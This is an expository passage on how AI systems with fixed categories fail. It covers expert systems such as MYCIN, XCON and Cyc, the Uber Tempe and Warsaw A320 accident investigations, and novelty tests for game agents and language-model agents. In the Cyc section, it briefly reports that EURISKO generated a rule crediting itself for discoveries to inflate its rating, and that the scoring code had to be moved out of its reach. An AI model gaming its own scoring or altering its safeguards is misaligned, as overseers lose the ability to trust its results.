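*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, gives a more famous, hypothetical example. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, asked about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might conclude that the car has measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum pictured an expert system's competence as a high plateau that ends in a cliff. They pictured human competence as a broader plateau with a gentler slope at its edge, because people can fall back on general knowledge such as "living things get diseases".

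To detect a mistake, a program needs something to compare its answer with. MYCIN would have to predict the patient's condition over the next few days and compare it with a goal such as survival, but it makes no prognosis and has no term for survival. It computes a treatment from the findings, and every rule may have worked exactly as the specialists intended even if the treatment is wrong. The skin program would need the information that its subject is a car. Its questions cover age, colour and location on the body, and the car's owner can answer them all truthfully. If the program has no place to enter "this is a car", nothing in its record contradicts measles.

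MYCIN's designers told the user about the equivalent assumption. The instructions in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* include the line "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." The physician is supposed to check this, since the program can't.

How much this matters depends on the physician. McCarthy expected her to know that cholera patients need fluids and to look elsewhere for how to give them. When he asked experts whether MYCIN should be sold to doctors, some said yes, if someone kept its knowledge up to date, and others said no, because it couldn't recognize its limits. At the time of his lecture, nobody had put it into routine use, so the cholera case was a test input rather than a real patient. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984), a questioner argued that the patient is safe only if at least two of the three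 parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that whether MYCIN needed it as well was "not clear". His criticism applies more strongly to a system that acts on its own conclusions.

It is also debatable whether the cholera case shows a gap in MYCIN's ontology or only a missing fact, because the answer depends on which repair one has in mind. A designer could add a rule to replace fluids at once if the organism is cholera. The program would then give good advice while still having no concept of death, which would suggest that only a fact had been missing. But every other disease that kills by dehydration would need its own rule, whereas a program that could reason about fluid loss could handle all of them, including diseases its designers had never considered.

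Designers left out the deeper understanding partly for speed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, distinguished "high-road" systems, which reason in small steps from basic facts, from "middle-road" ones, which apply experts' ready-made knowledge and tactics. High-road systems were usually too slow for large practical problems and were used only for research.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

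The car and the cholera patient were strange inputs to systems whose lists stayed the same. For XCON, a system for configuring computers, the subject matter itself kept changing. Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ordered machines as collections of parts, and technical editors checked by hand that the parts would work together. This continued until DEC brought in John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to build XCON, a rule-based program first called R1.

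XCON was a commercial success. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Its setting was about as favourable to a fixed ontology as any, because DEC designed the parts and so could know exactly which ones existed.

Even so, the list kept changing. XCON began with about 750 rules and grew to some 6,200 over seven years. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge once the system was in use, and reports DEC's estimate that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed every year. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, engineers have to revise about 12 every working day, and each revision might interfere with a rule someone else wrote. The system still performed well, but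 changing it became so difficult that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it.

XCON shows that people can keep a closed vocabulary in step with a changing world if they are willing to pay for the upkeep. But DEC always knew when a new part was coming, an advantage few others would have. A hospital gets no advance notice of a new disease, so its staff have to recognize that their list of diseases is out of date before they can update it.

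### Cyc: curing brittleness with a bigger ontology

Lenat thought the cure was to give programs vastly more general knowledge, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to do it. He had already tried letting a program invent its own concepts. His Automated Mathematician (1976) started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reportedly reached the natural numbers and the primes, then ran out of worthwhile things to do because it could create new concepts but not new rules of thumb.

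Its successor, EURISKO, could also rewrite its rules of thumb. In a 1983 account, Lenat described a rule, generated by the program, that earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO produced a valuable conjecture. Since EURISKO could modify any safeguard he wrote into its code, Lenat eventually moved the small part of the code that kept score beyond the program's reach. An ontology that a system can revise freely therefore has its own dangers. EURISKO also stopped producing new ideas, and Lenat concluded that people would have to supply the knowledge by hand.

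*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes McCarthy on brittleness and attributes the problem to a lack of real-world knowledge. A person whose expertise runs out can use encyclopedia facts, common sense, or an analogy with a distant field. A stuck doctor, for example, might think of treatment as a war against the disease and try to "contain" it. Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to do the same. If it had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could suggest that someone write one.

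They also expected the work to get easier over time. Copying and editing a similar entry is quicker than writing one from scratch, and a similar entry is more likely to exist as the collection grows. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn by reading, so that people would no longer have to enter most of it by hand.

The early entries show why this was slow. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in the sentence "Grebes have small wings", about a family of water birds, though a human reader hardly notices any ambiguity. The wings might be short in absolute terms, for instance, or compared with those of other water birds, or in proportion to the grebe's own body. Lenat's team gave each meaning its own kind of relation in the ontology. The intended meaning was that grebes' wings are smaller in proportion to their bodies than those of a typical water bird.

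Much of the knowledge Cyc needed was too obvious for anyone to have published. Lenat (1995) notes that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Cyc's staff wrote such statements, called assertions, in a formal language based on logic so that software could combine them. A program with the assertion that only living things get diseases would have some grounds for rejecting a diagnosis of measles for a car.

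#### Contexts

A single list of a million truths soon contradicts itself, and in standard logic a contradiction lets a program prove anything. Cyc deals with this by dividing its assertions into microtheories, the contexts in which they hold. Stanford Magazine gives the example of "Vampires don't exist" in one microtheory and "Dracula is a vampire" in another. Contexts can also represent times, so "Socrates is alive" holds in 420 BC but not in 1995.

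Contexts would address one of the subtler mismatches in the emergency department, where nurses start to enter "infection" only after a laboratory test. An ontology with microtheories could keep the old and new meanings apart, and software could translate between them. But someone would first have to notice that the nurses had changed how they used the term and record which context each entry belonged to.

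Cyc also marks many assertions as true only by default. It can conclude that a bird flies, and withdraw the conclusion if it is then given the fact that the bird is a penguin. This allows for exceptions to Cyc's existing rules, provided that someone has entered the exception or Cyc can derive it from other assertions.

#### Scale and results

The most detailed history of the project is Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, which puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu concludes that the project failed. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the essay's summary, according to which Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came.

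Around 1990, Cyc's developers expected it to be able to take over much of its own learning by about 1995. In 2001, Lenat predicted that it would have 100 million assertions by 2007, roughly what he thought a typical person knows, and that members of the public would enter most of them over the internet. Two decades later it had less than a third of that. In 2016 he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, but he meant that most of what remained to be added was specialized knowledge.

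Cyc had two separate goals: to be less brittle and to teach itself to be generally intelligent. It never achieved the second, but it may still have achieved the first, which is more relevant to a fixed ontology. A system with 30 million assertions might handle a rusty car sensibly and still be unable to learn chemistry by reading about it. There is little evidence on whether Cyc was less brittle, because it never performed on public benchmarks and its publications mostly described ways of adding knowledge, seldom the results people got from using it.

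### The case for Cyc

Cyc found paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organizations that asked for its help with tasks such as preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading. In the same article, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, credits Cyc with techniques that now affect most people's lives, such as ways to represent context.

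The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to look for patients for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system was meant to return matching patients and the reasoning behind each choice, which is an advantage in medicine because a doctor may need to check why a patient qualifies. But even after three decades of work on general knowledge, the developers first had to add new information to Cyc's knowledge base to extend its ontology to this field.

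Liu argues that all known commercial uses of Cyc relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and that there is no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over competitors. This is a reasonable inference from public information, though a company that works for intelligence agencies and banks may have successes it can't disclose.

Shortly before he died in 2023, Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They proposed joining Cyc to large language models, which are fluent but can state falsehoods with confidence. Cyc could check a model's statements by explicit reasoning, and the model could suggest new assertions for Cyc. The proposal no longer relies on the hand-built ontology alone. It gives the ontology the narrower job of catching errors, and the ontology could catch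 only those that its terms can express.

Others still think that AI needs a shared store of explicit knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, but regards Cyc as an experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri et al., 2025), which grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, proposes an open successor to Cyc, made of knowledge modules that many groups would contribute under agreed conventions and test in practical applications. This answers the complaint about secrecy and may also make the upkeep affordable, but contributors would have to agree on what their terms mean, which was hard even within a single company.

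### Why the failures are hard to attribute

Cyc's history can't prove that no ontology can be big enough, because there was no comparable system to test it against. Nobody built a second Cyc with the same staff and money but a smaller vocabulary, or with the same vocabulary and a better way of reasoning.

Reasoning was a separate and serious problem for Cyc. Its general logic engine was too slow, so Cycorp added specialized engines for particular kinds of question, and ended up with more than 1,100. A system like this can contain every concept and fact it needs and still fail to combine them in time, and a user can't tell from the outside whether it failed for that reason or because it lacked the knowledge.

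In 1991 the journalist Paul Wallich reported two mistakes with very different causes. Cyc once concluded that every human being was a friend of Lenat's, because everyone in its knowledge base was. It had the concepts "human" and "friend", but it either had too few facts about strangers or generalized too readily. In another system, a researcher had represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". The program also had a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they can't swim and have no friends to rescue them. Because gravity has no arms, legs or friends, the program concluded that gravity had drowned. This error came from a bad choice of concepts, so more facts about rivers wouldn't have helped.

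McCarthy chose cholera because he expected MYCIN to get it wrong, and DEC had good reason to publicize XCON's savings, so a count of such anecdotes is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would run into trouble. Language models have absorbed much everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it by hand, which counts against Lenat's belief that there was no shortcut. But they differ from Cyc in how they reason and in how much data they were trained on, so their success can't show how much of Cyc's trouble came from its ontology.

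## Accident investigations: objects and events with no adequate category

Accident investigators often have a full log of what a system computed, which the stories about Cyc's mistakes seldom included, so they can trace step by step how a gap in the system's concepts contributed to harm. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the technical background.

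### Four labels for everything on the road

The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

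Three design choices made these predictions unreliable for someone walking across the road:

- An "other" object had no goal. The software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that she would cross, based on her measured speed, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

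The second choice, discarding an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, made the other two worse. A program needs at least two positions to calculate speed, so each change of label could make a walking person appear to stand still. If the label stayed the same for the next measurement, the software had some history again, but it combined that history with the goal assigned to the label. For a "vehicle" or "bicycle", that goal was normally to follow its lane, not cross it.

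### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. The woman was walking from the central median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
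| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept predicting that the car's path would be clear. It then planned to pass the woman on her right. That would have worked for a static object, but she was walking in that direction. The plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

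The software had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to her. A person pushing a bicycle has features of two of the classes, which may explain some of the switching. More importantly, the software omitted a type of behaviour. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Unlike the moonrise at Thule, jaywalking was familiar to the company, which trained its human operators to watch for it. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

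### How cautious the response to "other" has to be

The "other" label works like a catch-all hypothesis, and 5.2 seconds before impact it was a reasonable description of what the lidar had detected. But the designers also had to decide how an unknown object would behave, and they assumed it would stay where it was, so the label didn't protect the woman. If they had over-approximated the object's movement by allowing it to go in any direction at walking speed, its possible positions would have included the car's lane from the start.

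Waiting until an unknown object is in the car's path can also leave too little time to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The woman was partly in its path only 1.5 seconds before impact. Braking then could not have stopped the car before it reached her, although it might have given her time to get clear.

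A cautious rule would therefore also have to cover objects beside the lane. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 3 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the car would have to slow for any unidentified object within about 3 metres of its path, or farther to allow for processing time. Engineers could have exempted the kerbs, signs and buildings on the company's maps, as with the warehouse shelves, but the car might still have braked often for bins and bags.

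The changing labels could also have served as a warning. An object classified as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a vehicle again, then as a bicycle probably doesn't fit any of those classes well. A program that kept the object's history could slow down after repeated relabelling, even if it never found the right label.

### The operator, the brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the software's categories, as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed this failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the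 woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB listed three failures by the company that contributed to the crash: it did not adequately assess safety risks, it oversaw its operators ineffectively, and it did too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also cited the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

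When the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began what the company called "action suppression". For one second it withheld braking while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert her that this had begun. The company had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

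The car had a separate Volvo emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo's system also used a short list of categories: vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals. Volvo later simulated the system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate the system's performance. But in a closed-course test by the British organization Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. The short list of categories was therefore probably not enough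 to cause the crash by itself.

The changes Uber made afterwards fit this reading. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it could brake hard even when that would only reduce the force of a crash. Volvo's system stayed on, each car had two operators again, and a camera monitored whether the driver was watching the road. The crossing goal extended the ontology, but none of the technical changes the NTSB lists added a new kind of object.

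Uber then simulated the crash with its newer software. It reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other improvements, so we can't tell from the simulation how much any one change contributed. Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, and a slower car has more time to check a hazard before it must brake hard.

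### Warsaw: when is an aircraft on the ground?

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two people died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft's definition of being on the ground delayed its braking.

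The definition controlled two devices. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Let L and R mean that the shock absorbers on the left and right main landing gear are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. Even when the pilots selected these devices, they worked only under the following conditions:

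- Spoilers: (L and R), or wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.
- Reversers: L and R.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. The investigator Peter Ladkin explains in his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that the wings produce more lift in a fast landing, which makes the aircraft harder to stop. The pilot also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the recorders registered the left gear on the ground only nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots had already tried the wheel brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but they could not override the lock-out on the spoilers and reversers. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

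It is unclear whether earlier braking would have prevented the overrun. From the moment the landing gear on both sides was on the runway until the runway ended, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second squared. If it had slowed at that rate from the moment the right gear touched down, it would have needed about 1,990 of the remaining 2,030 metres to stop. A margin of about 40 metres is too small for this rough estimate to settle the matter, especially because water on the runway was reducing the tyres' grip.

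The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after the windshear warning. They had landed with a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit and continued when they could still have aborted the landing. The commission added that the design of the braking systems and a manual with too little information about stopping distances at higher speeds had affected the crew's actions.

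### A missing category and a badly drawn one

The A320 had separate signals for the left and right landing gear, so its systems could represent the state "right side down, left side up", but the definition grouped this state with flight. In Tempe, the software at least recorded an unknown object several times. The A320's logic would not trigger such a warning, because "not on the ground" was a normal result. An "other" category would not have helped, just as it would not help a patient with sepsis whom the triage program has already filed under "infection".

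A missing category and a bad boundary also need different remedies. A designer can add the missing category or make the system respond more cautiously to unknown cases. Fixing a bad boundary means moving it, which can create errors on the other side. In 1991, a thrust reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 opened in flight and the aircraft crashed in Thailand, killing all 223 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-3Z9ER OE-LAV, Sunday 26 May 1991*. That was a different aircraft with different controls, but the crash shows why designers want strict conditions before a reverser can open.

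Suppose each landing-gear switch wrongly indicates "compressed" in flight once in 10,000 flights, and that the two switches fail independently. If the definition of "on the ground" requires both signals, the reversers will wrongly unlock about once in 100 million flights, compared with about once in 5,000 if either signal is enough. But requiring both also keeps the reversers locked whenever only one side is firmly on the runway.

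Regulators later required a compromise that let the spoilers open partially when only one main landing gear was compressed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998) gave airlines 12 months to activate this function, at an estimated cost of $1,020 for each of 132 American aircraft. The directive does not mention Warsaw, but its stated aim was to prevent delays in slowing down after landings in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. In effect, it added an intermediate state between "in the air" and "on the ground", with a weaker response that would do less harm if the classification was wrong.

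### The harms that a restriction prevents

Both investigations establish the chain of causes in detail, and the Tempe investigation times it to within a tenth of a second. They can't show how often the same restrictions prevented harm, because nobody investigates a flight on which the lock-out kept a reverser closed or a drive on which a car rightly ignored a bag at the roadside.

According to the Tempe records, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and had hit something in only two of them. In one of those two, a car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, but the NTSB summary doesn't include how the software had classified the bollard. These figures don't show how many "other" objects the cars passed, how many of those moved, or how often ignoring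 one avoided a dangerous stop. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate whether treating unknown objects as static did more harm than good overall.

A long record of harmless events can also mislead. Before the Lauda Air crash, according to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, thrust reversers had opened in flight on many kinds of aircraft without causing severe control problems. Regulators had therefore concentrated on preventing this during takeoff and landing, when they believed it could be catastrophic. The crash showed that they were largely wrong about the effects of a reverser opening in flight.

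## Experiments that present something outside the known categories

Experimenters usually fix a system's categories, test it on ordinary cases, and then introduce a case that none of the categories fits. Because they decide what the system encounters, they can count how often the restriction did no harm, which accident investigators rarely learn.

For the triage program, a researcher might add 20 patients with carbon monoxide poisoning to 100 who have one of the five listed conditions. She would measure detection (how many of the 20 the program flags as unfamiliar), adaptation (how many of the 20 still get suitable treatment) and false alarms (how many of the 100 it flags as unfamiliar). A single measure would be misleading, since a program that flagged every patient would detect every poisoning but wouldn't help the nurse.

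### Changing the rules of Monopoly

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, applied this design to game-playing agents in a programme called SAIL-ON. It began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). The Department of Defense hoped to use the research in disaster-relief robots and self-driving military vehicles. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete. Its agents were much more specialized than today's, so their scores are only of historical interest.

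Some teams invented the novelties and others built the agents. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists the eight levels at which a novelty could occur: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Each level had easy, medium and hard versions. The teams building agents knew the broad types of novelty but not the particular changes, so they couldn't prepare an agent for those changes. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* adds that agents had to react during play, without stopping to retrain.

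Each trial in the Monopoly tests consisted of 100 games against three simple opponents. At some point the testers made one change, such as a different hotel rent or a new order of squares, and kept it for the remaining games. Even a small change could alter the best strategy. With extra dice, for example, a player is less likely to land on neighbouring squares in consecutive turns. A colour group then earns less, while owning all four railways still pays well.

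Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe the agent that did best on most measures in one round of tests. It looks only one move ahead, because a single roll of the dice can ruin a longer plan. It discards moves that risk bankruptcy and, from the rest, picks the one that leads to the most valuable position. It values a position by adding up its assets, the rent it expects to gain or lose, and its prospects of completing a colour group.

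The agent can adapt because rents, dice and group sizes are variables in this calculation. If a colour group could earn rent R, the agent counts it as

R / 2ᵐ,

where m is the number of properties in the group that it still lacks. An agent that owns Boardwalk but not Park Place, the only other property in that group, therefore counts half the rent. If the testers give Boardwalk a colour of its own, m falls to 0 and the agent counts the rent in full, although nobody wrote a rule about recoloured squares. The agent reads some changes directly from the simulator's description of the board. It infers others from events, for example by using the dice rolls to update its estimate of how likely each number is.

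The independent testers reported these results:

| Change to the game | Detected by this agent | Detected by best competitor | Games won by this agent | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class of object or action, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| New class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
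| Changed attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed layout or grouping, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Changed layout or grouping, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Changed layout or grouping, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent detected most changes to attributes such as rents, for which it had variables, but fewer than half of the new classes. Once the hardest new classes appeared, it won 29% of its games, barely more than the 25% that each of four equally good players would average. These results are roughly what one would expect if the agent can revise the values in its ontology more easily than the classes.

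The agent could adapt to a change without detecting it. It missed about two thirds of the medium and hard changes to the layout, yet won more games after them than in the ordinary game. It could recalculate from the new positions without reporting that something had changed. A hospital might accept that if its patients recovered, but the staff wouldn't learn that their list was out of date.

The detection figures also combine two kinds of error. A trial counted as a success only if the agent detected the change and had raised no false alarm before it. Suppose an agent always notices a change but raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games. If the change comes in the fiftieth game, the agent has only a 61% chance of reaching it without a false alarm (0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61). A score of 40% could therefore come from an agent that misses most changes or from one that raises too many false alarms.

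In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Soni and colleagues (2023) later used logical reasoning to work out what kind of change had occurred. They reported that their agent had high detection rates in Monopoly, including for changes to the rules and to its own possible actions. *NovPhy* (2023) used the same test design in a physics game, combining eight novelties with five kinds of physical problem. Human players scored above 80% on most of the 40 combinations and, unlike the Monopoly agent, generally adapted better when they had detected the change.

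### Choosing the surprises

The score also depends on how much credit a safe refusal deserves. In the military scenario of *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, an agent gets 1 point if it handles the novelty and completes the mission, and half a point if it understands the novelty just well enough to justify aborting. Half a point may be fair for a mission that can wait, but too generous for a triage program that recognized Dev's poisoning as unfamiliar and left him in his chair.

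Experimenters also decide which novelties are worth testing. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) used software to generate possible rule changes for Monopoly. A person then picked some, programmed them, and measured their effect on an agent that won about 69% of ordinary games. When owners could collect rent only while they were in jail, the agent's win rate fell by more than 99%. When players lost $500 for passing Go, it rose by about 5%. The experimenters rated each change by how much it raised or lowered the win rate, and could revise any that made too little difference.

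Selecting disruptive changes makes tests more informative, but the changes no longer represent what an agent would ordinarily encounter. The failure rate measures how agents cope with disruptive surprises, but not what share of all surprises are disruptive. Bercasio and colleagues also propose filtering out novelties that don't alter the agent's observations. That would exclude some of the most dangerous mismatches, such as when a patient with sepsis and a patient with a sore throat have identical records that list "infection".

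### Language-model agents in altered software

Today's agents can describe far more than a Monopoly program can. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes them adaptable, using agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Its method, AGNI, starts with a successful solution and identifies a condition the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a particular folder. It then changes that condition without telling the agent, for example by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the grading stay the same. AGNI keeps an altered task only if the original solution now fails and a revised one succeeds.

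On 140 pairs of tasks from one collection, seven models averaged a success rate of 84.1% on the original versions and 53.4% on the altered ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the originals (94.5% to 89.4%) but worse on the altered versions (61.9% to 74.2%). Newer models may well show a smaller drop between the two versions.

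The models have the vocabulary to describe these changes, since any of the models can describe a read-only folder. So an open vocabulary doesn't guarantee that an agent will apply the right concept when it matters. When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. Most of the difficulty was in working out what had changed, and the rest in dealing with it.

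According to an AI judge's reading of the agents' step-by-step records, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was wrong in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the cause in 78.5% and revise its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. Because Grok-4.20 usually noticed that something was wrong, an alarm that only flagged unfamiliar situations might have helped it very little.

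Training on altered tasks helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, handle new ones. Practice on ordinary tasks raised its score from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered versions. When half of its practice tasks were altered versions of the other half, it reached 29.5% on new altered tasks. Singh and colleagues then trained a model to label each of its actions as "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" or "verify", which raised the figure to 37.9%. This closed vocabulary apparently helped the agent cope with novelty, but the labels describe steps in an investigation, so they don't limit what the agent can discover.

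Singh and colleagues caution that they tested single, curated changes and that their results don't establish how agents would perform in open-ended use. They also used GPT-5.5 to help create the tasks, and they dropped from AGNI any altered task that GPT-5.5 never solved.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can learn the hidden, unfamiliar rules of games over several rounds. Some of these rules deliberately contradict common knowledge. In one game, the agent has to learn from feedback which actions lead to promotion, because its expectations about real workplaces don't apply. The visible situation changes each round but the rule stays the same, so an agent can't succeed just by repeating moves that worked before.

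### Open-set recognition

Researchers who work on classifiers call the same problem open-set recognition. The classifier must label cases from the classes it knows and reject cases from any other class. An ordinary classifier can't reject anything because it divides all its probability among the known classes. In the formula that Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, gives for a typical neural network, each class k receives a score ℓₖ, and its probability is

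exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

where the sum covers every known class.

Suppose a network reads Dev's record and gives "infection" a score of 5 and each of the other four conditions a score of 0. The probability of infection is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 97%. If infection scored −5 and the others −10, the probability would be the same, because only the differences between scores matter. As with Bayes' rule, the result doesn't show when the record fits every condition on the list poorly.

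Dhamija (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, found this failure in systems that locate and label objects in images. The systems were trained to reject everything outside their classes, but they still labelled unknown objects as known ones, often with very high confidence. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) attributes the problem partly to classifiers assigning nearly all possible inputs to known classes, and partly to their learning features that are too specific to the training task. One remedy is to reject a new input if the network's internal representation of it is too far from those of known examples.

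Someone then has to choose the distance limit, and a stricter one catches more unknown cases but raises more false alarms. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unknown cases are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of patients with an unlisted condition and 5% of everyone else. If half of the patients in an experiment have an unlisted condition, about 95% of the flags are correct. If only one patient in 1,000 has one, fewer than 2% are correct, and a busy nurse might soon ignore the flags.

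### When the right answer is missing

The options in a multiple-choice question form a small closed vocabulary, so removing the correct one shows what a model does when its vocabulary is inadequate. Kim and Jung (2026) did this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* with 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options each. The models could reason in writing before answering and were instructed to abstain if no option was valid. A correct choice would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and abstaining would score 0.

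| Model | Correct with the right option present | Wrong choice after its removal | Wrong choice on questions the model had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
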